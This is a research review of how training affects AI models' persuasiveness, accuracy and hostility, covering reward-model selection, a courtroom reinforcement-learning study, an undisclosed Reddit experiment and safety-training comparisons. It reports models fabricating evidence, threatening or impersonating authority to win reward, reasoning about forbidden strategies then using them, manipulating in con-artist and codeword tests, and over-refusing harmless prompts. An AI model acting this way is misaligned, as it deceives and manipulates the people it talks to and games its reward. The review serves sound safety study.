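Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political positions. The experiments included 42,357 people, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants. The researchers told each model to argue for an assigned position without revealing this goal, and also gave it one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, while others recommended telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or giving facts and evidence.

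To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. Two professional fact-checkers rated the claims in 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84.

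### Copying successes and selecting replies

The researchers compared two methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They started from the pretrained-only versions and first fine-tuned both on 100,000 ordinary conversations, after removing refusals from the data.

One method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful conversations. The researchers left out the conversations of six weaker models. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final opinion from the initial one, the topic, and details such as age and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which participants finished furthest above the prediction. For example, if someone started at 40, was predicted to finish at 48, and finished at 70, the conversation scored 22. The researchers then trained both Llama models on 9,270 of the selected conversations, for three passes.

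The other method used a reward model to select each of the chatbot's replies from 12 candidates (20 in the third experiment), leaving the chatbot's own weights unchanged. To train the reward model, the researchers cut 56,283 conversations, including unsuccessful ones, into partial conversations that ended at different turns. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from a partial conversation how far the participant's opinion would move by the end. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped to keep it from memorising quirks of the training data.

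The table gives the persuasive effect of each version in percentage points, relative to the control group.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| SFT on successful conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward-model selection | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, selection raised the effect by 2.32 points, with a 95% interval from 1.89 to 2.75. SFT raised it by 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69, so it may have helped slightly or not at all.

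With a fine-tuned GPT-4o choosing its replies, the small Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But the comparison overstates how persuasive the small model is on its own.

Selection had a much smaller effect on commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The researchers suggest this is because these models' candidate replies are more alike, so the reward model has less variety to select from.

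The two methods had opposite effects on accuracy in the Llama models:

| Method | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.26 | +0.42 | +4.89 |
| Reward-model selection | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |

SFT probably improved accuracy because the Llama models were copying more accurate models. The training examples excluded conversations from the six weaker models, and among models fine-tuned on the same ordinary conversations, larger ones made a higher share of accurate claims. GPT-4o also conducted every conversation in one of the two rounds that supplied the examples. If this explanation is right, training on randomly chosen conversations from the same strong models should raise accuracy just as much, but the researchers did not test this.

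The 2.22-point loss of accuracy from selection is small and a little uncertain. The accuracy figures exclude about a quarter of the conversations, which contained no checkable claims. Since selection led to more claims, it may have changed which conversations were compared. On the commercial models, selection caused no significant loss of accuracy, but it also added little persuasiveness.

### Do false claims persuade people?

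The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how many checkable claims it made. The prompt to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. In the third experiment, it produced about 22 claims per conversation, compared with 4. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

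The number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness. In the same experiment, a prompt to emphasise what other people believe produced 12 claims per conversation but was slightly less persuasive than the basic prompt. And if each claim adds 0.30 points, the 1.15 extra claims that came with reward-model selection account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model probably selected for other qualities too, such as answering the participant's objection.

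Models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The false claims might themselves persuade people, or they might be a by-product of making so many claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. When they told Llama 405B to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive (an estimated change of −0.73 points, which could be due to chance). Across all the conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers held the total number of claims constant.

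The test with made-up information is weak, because the instruction had little effect on how much the model made up. But the SFT result also suggests that false claims contributed little to persuasion, since the Llama models became nearly five points more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

The errors matter to anyone who talks to a system built to persuade, even if they are a by-product. The researchers estimated which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information would be most persuasive, and looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 30.0% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

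### Two versions of GPT-4o

The largest difference that the researchers attribute to training was between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. In a direct comparison across all conditions of the third experiment, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower.

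By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that pretraining a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.59 points. They treat the two versions as equal in size and attribute the whole difference to the training OpenAI did after pretraining. OpenAI does not disclose that training, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meant to change the model's persuasiveness. Training the model to give more detailed answers could plausibly have produced both changes.

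### Reinforcement learning in a simulated courtroom

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights rather than only selecting replies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used it to train small models to win arguments in court.

Their game uses records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model in training plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a judge who cannot see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the judge gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

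reward = final probability of guilt − initial probability of guilt + a small bonus for correct formatting.

A neutral judge starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about four and eight billion weights) for 100 steps on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100.

The model that played the judge also checked the prosecutor's arguments for 42 strategies, 11 of which the researchers classify as misaligned. Four distort the facts, for instance by inventing evidence or misstating what a witness said. The other seven pressure the judge, for instance by making threats or impersonating an authority. Some are fairly mild, such as "belief coercion", which includes telling the judge that the probability of guilt is now over 90%.

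Against the stubborn judge, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The highest possible shift is 0.90, so the judge usually ended up almost certain of guilt. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. Fabricated claims more than quadrupled, from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained 4B model cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

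The models also invented more facts in two games they had not trained on. In one they played someone selling a house, and in the other a nutritionist advising a patient.

The courtroom setup made fabrication unusually rewarding. The judge was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but its reward did not depend on honesty. In a real court, a juror could doubt the video and a defence lawyer could ask to see it.

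Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 courtroom transcripts, adjusting for the strength of each case, and found that inventing and misrepresenting evidence were among the strategies most closely associated with success. Some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument, were too. False claims did not seem to work in the British experiments. The difference may be that a chatbot discussing politics can draw on any fact in its training data, whereas the prosecutor had a short list of facts and could add to it only by making something up.

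Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes rather than lies. When models were asked whether each of the same set of invented claims was true of the case, those that had trained for longer wrongly accepted more of them. They also made more errors when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately.

### Attempts to keep the persuasion honest

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies, all against the stubborn judge:

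- **Instructions.** A prompt that listed the permitted and forbidden strategies reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% in the 4B model and 13.8% in the 8B model before reinforcement learning. Training then wore the benefit away. In some transcripts, the model's reasoning named the forbidden strategies and its argument used them anyway.
- **Clean examples.** Adding SFT on 614 transcripts without misaligned strategies made the initial reduction larger, at between 16% and 45%. This too faded during reinforcement learning, though models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts stayed somewhat better.
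- **Spotting fabrications.** Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognising invented claims, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.
- **A penalty.** The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy in a trial. Together with the instructions, this cut such strategies by 56.7% in the 4B model and 55.3% in the 8B model after 200 steps.

The penalty worked because using a forbidden strategy increased the reward only if it raised the final probability of guilt by more than 30 percentage points. But the models' shift in belief improved by only about a quarter, compared with 76% and 132% after training without the penalty or the list of strategies. The best compromise combined instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts and the penalty. It reduced misaligned strategies by 72.1% and 60.5% and improved the shift in belief by 31.0% and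 48.5%.

The penalty reduced pressure on the judge more than it reduced distortion, possibly because it applied only once per strategy, however often the model used that strategy. Six invented exhibits therefore drew the same penalty as one, which left no incentive to stop after the first. A penalty for each fabricated claim might reduce distortion more.

Results were similar with a 14-billion-parameter model and with a different model as the judge, but no humans served as judges. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditing model's verdicts on 30 transcripts, but they reviewed its answers rather than labelling the arguments independently. None of the transcripts came from a model trained on belief shift alone, where the main increase in fabrication appeared.

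### The undisclosed test on Change My View

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested a fine-tuned model on people who did not know that they were in an experiment. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how they used AI-run accounts to reply to posts on Change My View between November 2024 and March 2025. They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

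- **Generic** replies came from models that saw only the post.
- **Personalised** replies came from models that also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier writing.
- **Community-aligned** replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas.

For every post, the system wrote 16 draft replies, and an LLM judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted.

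| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-aligned (fine-tuned) | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The fine-tuned model did better than ordinary users but only about half as well as models without this training. These results reflect decisions by real posters, whereas LLM judges scored the models trained on hostile forum replies. The results are consistent with the finding that imitating forum users makes a strong model less convincing.

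Part of the gap between the fine-tuned replies and the other two kinds could be a difference between models, because the fine-tuned replies all came from GPT-4o, while the others came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. If the groups were equal in size, the 7.8-point gap between generic and fine-tuned replies has a margin of error of about ±7.3 points, so the interval only just excludes zero. The team also dropped posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. This would bias the comparison if one kind of reply led more people to delete their posts.

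The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, but the forum's users had not consented to it or to being profiled. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses 1,532 comments released from the experiment, reports that the team contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had finished. The moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The team's preprint was also taken down.

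### Why examples and rewards have different effects

The quality of the training examples may partly explain why SFT failed to help. The Zurich examples came from forum users, who probably argued less well than GPT-4o. The British examples came mostly from models at least as persuasive as the Llama models trained on them, which may be why that training did no harm.

Good examples are also hard to find, because success in one conversation depends heavily on the person. Suppose participants' final opinions differ from the predictions with a standard deviation of 15 points, and real differences in quality between conversations contribute a standard deviation of only 2. In the top quarter of conversations, final opinions would average about 19 points above the predictions. But quality would account for only 2²/15², or 1.8%, of the variance, so these conversations would be only 0.34 points better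 than average, and a model that copied them perfectly would gain almost nothing.

A reward model is trained on data from the same unpredictable people, but that data includes failures as well as successes, so the model can learn what tends to separate them. It then uses this to score new replies at every turn. If its scores correlated at 0.5 with the true quality of replies, and quality again had a standard deviation of 2 points, the reply it scored highest out of 12 would be about 1.6 points better than average. These numbers are invented, but they show how data that is nearly useless as examples to imitate can still help train a reward model.

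The risk to accuracy also comes from the reward, which depends on whether people change their minds. It penalizes errors only when they make the model less persuasive, and participants in a short conversation can rarely check what they read. SFT on accurate conversations, by contrast, teaches the model to imitate their accuracy.

Accuracy may fall further when training optimizes more strongly for the reward. Choosing from 12 replies can make any kind of reply at most 12 times as common. If 1% of a chatbot's candidate replies contain an invented statistic, and the reward model always scores those highest, then 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, of the chosen replies will contain one. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have already changed. In the courtroom, the share of trials with fabricated evidence approached 100% when the models trained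 against the stubborn judge. The game's trusting judge and short list of evidence probably contributed too, so a chatbot trained this way on real people might invent less.

### Did anyone measure toxicity?

None of these three studies reports a toxicity score, so they cannot show whether persuasion training makes a model more hostile. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether they had enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. Those ratings would probably fall if a chatbot became openly rude, but they would also fall if it became dull. Other researchers cannot score the conversations for toxicity because the raw logs are private.

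Of the 11 misaligned strategies in the courtroom study, the closest to toxicity are threats, discouragement and forcing someone to conform through group pressure. Insults are not on the list, and appeals to guilt, fear and anger are classed as acceptable. A prosecutor could therefore become nastier about the defendant without the audit recording it. Wei and colleagues have released their code, so others could repeat the training and run a toxicity classifier on the arguments.

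The Zurich experiment would be the most relevant of the three, because it included a model trained on replies from Change My View. Researchers could score the released comments for toxicity and compare the fine-tuned model's comments with the rest, if the data include which model wrote each one. But a team member approved every comment before posting it, so the scores could miss hostility in rejected drafts.

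## Does safety training make a model less able to persuade, or only less willing?

Rewarding persuasive replies can make a model change more minds, and safety fine-tuning could do the opposite. The evidence so far suggests that safety fine-tuning mostly makes models less willing to argue for harmful claims, and that they argue about as well as before when they do try. But none of the studies discussed here measured how much a model changed people's beliefs both before and after safety fine-tuning, so it may also make models somewhat less able to persuade.

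### What each explanation predicts

If safety fine-tuning reduces ability, the model should change fewer minds on every topic, including harmless ones such as library fees. If it reduces only willingness, the model should refuse or hedge on harmful topics and remain as persuasive as before on the rest.

The average change in belief mixes the two:

average change = a × e + (1 − a) × n,

where a is the share of conversations in which the model tries to persuade, e is the average change when it tries, and n is the average change when it doesn't. A loss of willingness lowers a, and a loss of ability lowers e.

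Suppose a model tries to persuade people in every conversation and moves their opinions by an average of 10 points, and after safety fine-tuning the average falls to 6. The model might still try every time but move people by only 6 points. It might try in 60% of conversations, as effectively as before, and refuse in the rest. Or it might try in 80% and argue for the opposite side in the other 20%, moving those people 10 points the other way.

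To tell unwillingness from inability, researchers need to record whether a model tries to persuade as well as what its audience believes. Even then, a reluctant model can be mistaken for a less able one, because Kowal and colleagues' evaluator judges only whether the model tried, so a half-hearted argument full of caveats counts the same as a determined one.

Safety fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* compares the finished o3-mini with a "pre-mitigation" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse unsafe requests. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the pre-mitigation version refused 1% of the time and the finished model 12%. So if a safety-trained model persuades less on harmless topics, refusals could still be the reason.

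### Willingness depends on the topic

In a 2025 test by Kowal and colleagues, every model tried to persuade the user of all the harmless facts and opinions. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, ever refused to argue for claims about controversial issues or undermining human control of AI. Those three and Llama 3.1 8B also refused to argue for some conspiracy claims.

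All the models held back to some extent on plainly harmful claims, but about half of them still tried often. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in around 30% of cases. GPT-4o did so in most, though its rate varied with the kind of harm:

| Subject of the claim | GPT-4o attempted persuasion | GPT-4o refused |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | 91% | 9% |
| Physical violence | 83% | 16% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 32% |
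| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 39% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 38% |

In the remaining cases, GPT-4o replied without arguing for the claim.

The researchers turned 100 of these claims into direct requests for help with the same acts. GPT-4o refused all 100, although it had tried to persuade the user of 59 of the claims. Its safety training had apparently taught it to refuse help with a crime much more reliably than to avoid recommending one. Kowal and colleagues also found that removing a model's safeguards makes it try to persuade more often on harmful topics, with almost no difference on harmless ones.

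If safety training made the model less willing to persuade, we would expect this pattern. But the test does not measure how good the arguments are, so it cannot rule out that the model also became less able to persuade.

Later models differ widely in how often they argue for harmful claims. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful claims. The two models refused 15–20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracies or for undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost all the plainly harmful claims, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

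Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate also depended on how much it reasoned before answering. The rate was about 90% on the low reasoning setting and 25% on the high one, while the setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. An attempt rate measured at one setting can therefore misrepresent a model that people use at several.

Kowal and colleagues also discuss Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Google found that the model was more willing to manipulate people than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was better at doing so. On average, its odds of changing someone's belief were roughly double those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out chance. Kowal and colleagues think Gemini 3 Pro is probably both more willing and more effective. Even if they are right, it might be more effective because it is newer and more capable, regardless of its safety training.

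### GPT-4o with and without its safeguards

A better comparison uses two versions of one model and measures what people believe. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

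The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had fine-tuned to refuse as little as possible. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard model, but the prompt told it to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Attempts when told to promote the conspiracy | Average rise in belief when promoting | Average fall in belief when debunking |
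|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 97% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 97% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 85% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The debunking results come closest to a test on harmless topics. The version without safeguards and the standard one both tried to debunk almost every time, so refusals can't explain any difference in persuasiveness. The standard model was slightly more persuasive, with a 95% interval for the difference from 2.2 points worse to 3.7 points better. If the safeguards weakened its arguments, they probably reduced its effect by less than a fifth.

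When promoting conspiracies, the standard model was about 1.7 points less persuasive, but the interval ran from 3.9 points less persuasive to 0.4 points more. The two experiments also used separately recruited participants, so part of either difference could be due to who took part.

Removing safeguards may have changed other properties too. The altered version wrote about 820 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for the standard model, though both made 12 to 13 checkable claims about the conspiracy. When debunking, 11.8% of the altered version's claims were false, compared with 4.5% of the standard model's. The two models were about equally convincing.

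A more basic weakness of the comparison is that a model whose safeguards someone has removed differs from one that never had them. If OpenAI's safety training had made GPT-4o worse at arguing, training it to stop refusing might not have restored the lost skill, and both versions would be equally weak. FAR.AI also designed its method to keep the quality of the replies unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o's tendency to refuse was not reducing its persuasiveness on these topics, but weaker evidence about safety training as a whole.

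### Unwilling models that still change minds

The fourth experiment tested newer models with their standard safeguards. When told to promote a conspiracy, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% of conversations, argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%.

As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince, slightly more than it fell when standard GPT-4o was deliberately debunking. GPT-5.2 could evidently change people's minds but would rarely do so in favour of a conspiracy. Researchers who looked only at the average change, and not at what the model had argued, might have concluded that GPT-5.2 was bad at persuasion.

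Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracies by 23.2 points, the most of the four models. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, almost never argued for plainly harmful claims in Kowal and colleagues' tests. If Opus 4.6 also rarely argues for such claims, its safety training has left it highly persuasive on topics the training does not cover.

### Telling a model to be truthful

The third experiment shows how a safeguard can affect both willingness and effectiveness. When instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy in 85.2% of conversations. In the other 14.8%, it often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

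The formula above gives a rough idea of how much each part contributed. The overall rise was 4.55 points, so the average rise when the model tried was

e = (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

The standard model's effect was 11.9 points. About 4 of the 7 points lost therefore came from less effective arguments, and about 3 from conversations in which the model did not argue for the conspiracy. The split is approximate because GPT-4o may have argued mainly for the conspiracies that were easiest to defend.

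The instruction made it harder for GPT-4o to argue for claims that were mostly false. It did not make the model worse at arguing in general, since debunking was about as effective as before. Safety fine-tuning that teaches a model to be truthful might likewise make it less persuasive on false claims, even when it tries, without reducing its skill on true ones.

Truthfulness did not remove the effect entirely. Costello and colleagues found that a model can mislead people by choosing and arranging true statements.

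### OpenAI's tests before and after safety training

OpenAI has tested some models before and after training them to refuse. In one test, people saw two short political messages for social media and chose the more persuasive one. According to the *o1 system card* (2024), the pre-mitigation version of o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two were nearly equal. The finished o1 has no score because it refused the task.

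Safety training removed o1's willingness to write political persuasion, but because the model refused, we can't tell whether it also lost any ability. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to test o1 before and after safety training on persuasion that the finished model would still write, such as arguments about whether guests should take off their shoes.

OpenAI did use topics like that one in a separate test based on Change My View. People rated how persuasive replies were from 1 to 5, and a reply from GPT-4o, o1 or another recent OpenAI model had roughly an 80–90% chance of outscoring one by a human user. GPT-4o was a released model with safety training, so that training doesn't prevent a model from arguing well. But OpenAI gives no separate result for versions without safety training, and the raters judged how persuasive the replies seemed, not whether the replies changed their minds.

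In another test, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. o1 obtained a payment in 24% of 1,000 conversations before safety training and in 27% of another 1,000 afterwards. The difference has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so it could be due to chance. The share of the available money that o1 obtained fell from 5% to 4%.

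Safety training had clearer effects on other models. It significantly reduced how often o1-mini and o1-preview obtained payments and how much money they received. The pre-mitigation o3-mini obtained a payment in 79% of conversations, and the finished model did so less often. OpenAI says safety measures may reduce a model's capacity for manipulation in this test.

Unwillingness could explain these reductions just as well. A model that refuses to play a con artist earns nothing, however skilled it is. If the finished o3-mini had refused a quarter of the time and otherwise performed as before, its rate would have fallen from 79% to about 59%. OpenAI could settle this by counting refusals separately and comparing the two versions only in conversations where the model didn't refuse.

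OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* includes a word game in which a model tries to make GPT-4o say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time. The card gives no result for the version without safety training because GPT-4.5 does not refuse this task. That omission makes sense if safety training affects results only through refusals, but this is uncertain. Comparing the two versions on a task that neither refuses would be the best way to test whether safety training reduces the ability to persuade.

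The money and codeword results all come from deceiving another model, so they may not apply to people. OpenAI was reconsidering its approach by the time it released GPT-4.5, because real influence also depends on who receives a message, how widely it spreads and how often people see it.

### Can harmless training make a model more willing?

If safety training mainly makes a model less willing to persuade, later training could make it more willing again. Chang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by counting attempts to persuade in the model's first reply. Their version of the test leaves out the instruction to persuade.

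They first tried steering the model, at single layers and then at all layers, using directions for three traits: being evil, flattering the user and making things up. The model showed the traits, but its rate of persuasion attempts did not rise consistently. The largest exception they describe for single layers was on conspiracy claims, where steering towards making things up raised the rate from 24% to 28%.

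A fourth direction, for persuasion, worked no better than the other three. It should have had an advantage, because the researchers built it using 36 pairs of replies from the persuasion test. No steered version of the model argued for a plainly harmful claim.

Fine-tuning had much larger effects. In one run, Chang and colleagues trained the model on stereotypically evil replies written by another model. In the other, already described, they trained it on truthful arguments from Anthropic's persuasion dataset about harmless topics.

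| Kind of claim | Before fine-tuning | After SFT on truthful, harmless arguments | After SFT on evil replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Training on the harmless arguments also raised the rate of persuasion attempts on harmless opinions from 59% to 72%. Before training, the model usually gave both sides of a question, but afterwards it often argued for one. When a user said that fresh juice was no better than bottled, the original model called this a thoughtful perspective and mentioned the merits of each. The fine-tuned model wrote that the taste of fresh juice was "simply unparalleled".

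The model may have learned to argue for whatever claim a user mentions. In training, each prompt was a claim and each reply argued for it. In the published test conversations, the user restates the claim while rejecting it, which may have been enough to trigger the same response. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by training another copy of the model on balanced discussions of the same claims and checking whether attempts to persuade still rise.

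Even if this explanation is right, the side effect matters, because a developer could train a model only on true arguments about harmless subjects and get one that argues for conspiracy theories without being asked. However, the model still did not argue for 96 of the 100 plainly harmful claims.

The results come from one small model and a single random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run. The rise on conspiracies is too large to be explained by the researchers' choice of claims, but another run could produce a noticeably different figure. Nobody checked the automatic evaluator's judgments against human ones for this version of the test.

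The test also counts only arguments for a given claim, so the evaluator records no attempt when the model argues against a conspiracy theory. That suits a study of harmful persuasion but makes other results hard to interpret. After training on evil replies, attempts to persuade users of harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to convince users of falsehoods. But the simulated users already doubted the facts, so a model that just agreed with them would get the same low score.

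The study also doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model's arguments would convince anyone. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a different model on arguments from the same Anthropic dataset and measured the effect on people. They first trained an existing version of Llama 3.1 8B, altered to refuse less, on text from conspiracy websites. They then gave one copy further SFT on the persuasive arguments.

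In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The copy of the model with additional SFT changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the copy trained only on conspiracy texts. Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear benefit from SFT in their much larger experiments, but their models had already been trained on ordinary conversations. The extra training in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment may have improved the model's arguments or made it more willing to take a side, and the change in attitudes alone doesn't show which.

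GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. Safety training may not be the reason, because GPT-4 also differs from the Llama models in many other ways. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test the standard Llama 3.1 8B with its safeguards in place, so their experiment cannot show how much those safeguards affect persuasion.

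## Can a model learn to argue well without learning the hostility?

Several training methods aim to teach a model the arguments in hostile replies without the hostility. On Change My View, the simplest method made a small model less abusive with no loss of judged persuasiveness. Refined versions of it reduced hostility modestly in two of three larger models and increased it in the third. A different method reduced hostility much more but made one model write nonsense. Persuasiveness fell sharply in all three larger models with every method, so nobody has yet shown that a capable model can learn to argue from such data.

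### Asking for hostility during training

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data and leaves the replies alone. Wichers and colleagues applied it to Change My View in four steps:

1. They took posts paired with persuasive but hostile replies.
2. Before each post, they added an instruction that asked for the hostility, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post:".
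3. They trained the model to produce the original reply to this altered prompt.
4. They tested the model on new posts with a neutral instruction, "Write a response to this post:".

The invented reply about library fees argues that people who owe money stay away, and it ends with an insult. After a neutral instruction, the insult is improbable, so training has to make the model more likely to insult people in general. If the prompt asks for a mean reply, an insult is already probable, and the model has little left to learn from it. The request doesn't make the argument about people who owe money more probable, so the model still has to learn that. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes requesting the unwanted behaviour as removing the pressure on the model to internalise it.

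This could work because of how supervised fine-tuning updates a model. If the model gives the next token of the example reply a probability p, the training step pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the first word of the insult has a probability of 0.02 after the neutral instruction and 0.60 after the mean one. Using the mean instruction then reduces the push from 0.98 to 0.40. A word from the argument that has a probability of 0.10 after either instruction gets a push of 0.90 in both cases.

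Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the same method independently and used it to train a model on replies that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model replied in English when the instruction was removed, but still in capitals.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured how training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" replies pushed its internal activations in a direction associated with evil behaviour. Plain fine-tuning pushed them further in that direction, but with inoculation prompts the push was close to zero. This difference can't fully explain why inoculation works, because it still worked when the researchers removed the push in that direction altogether.

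### Results on Change My View

Wichers and colleagues tested five inoculation prompts on the small pretrained-only Qwen model and compared them with the simpler approach of using plain fine-tuning and asking for a nice and respectful response only at test time. Four of the five lowered the harassment score more than this approach did. Strong wording ("very mean and disrespectful") worked better than weaker wording ("harassing"), and instructions unrelated to hostility, such as to answer in English, were less effective.

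The prompt that failed was "Write a response to this post which will trigger a moderation API:". A model that has only been pretrained may have learned little about which replies trigger one.

The four successful prompts also slightly raised the model's persuasiveness, though the judge's suspected preference for politer replies could explain the gain. There was no sign that becoming more civil weakened the model's arguments, but they were poor throughout, so they had little room to get worse.

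Before training, the researchers measured how much harassment the model produced with each prompt. This correlated at 0.69 with how well the prompt later protected against harassment, so a developer could compare many prompts this way and train with only the most promising one. But the paper lists only nine training prompts for this task, including the neutral and unrelated ones, so the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from about 0.05 to 0.93. In the other settings where the researchers could measure the correlation, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

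On this task, the inoculated model scored lower for harassment than the model with plain fine-tuning when both were asked for a mean reply, even though inoculation pairs such requests with abuse during training. It was also no more likely to comply with other harmful requests.

When the researchers used inoculation prompts with forum data that contained no toxic replies, toxicity and persuasiveness did not change significantly, but the model became worse at following instructions in general. A likely reason is that every example paired a request for a mean reply with a civil reply, which taught the model to ignore instructions. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection from inoculation prompts weakens with longer training.

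### A formula for what the model learns

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula that predicts when the method will suppress the wrong trait. Let D be the level of a trait that the training data reward, and E the level that the model already shows before training when it gets the training prompt. If training continues until the model matches the data, the trait changes by D − E under that prompt. Suppose that a share k of this change carries over when the developer takes the prompt away. Then, with a neutral prompt,

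change in trait = k × (D − E).

If k is 1, everything the model learns carries over, and if k is 0, it all stays tied to the training prompt.

In the invented example below, k is 0.8 and the inoculation prompt asks for a mean reply. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Neutral prompt, before training | Training data (D) | Mean prompt, before training (E) | Change | Neutral prompt, after training |
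|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10 | 40 | 35 | +4 | 14 |
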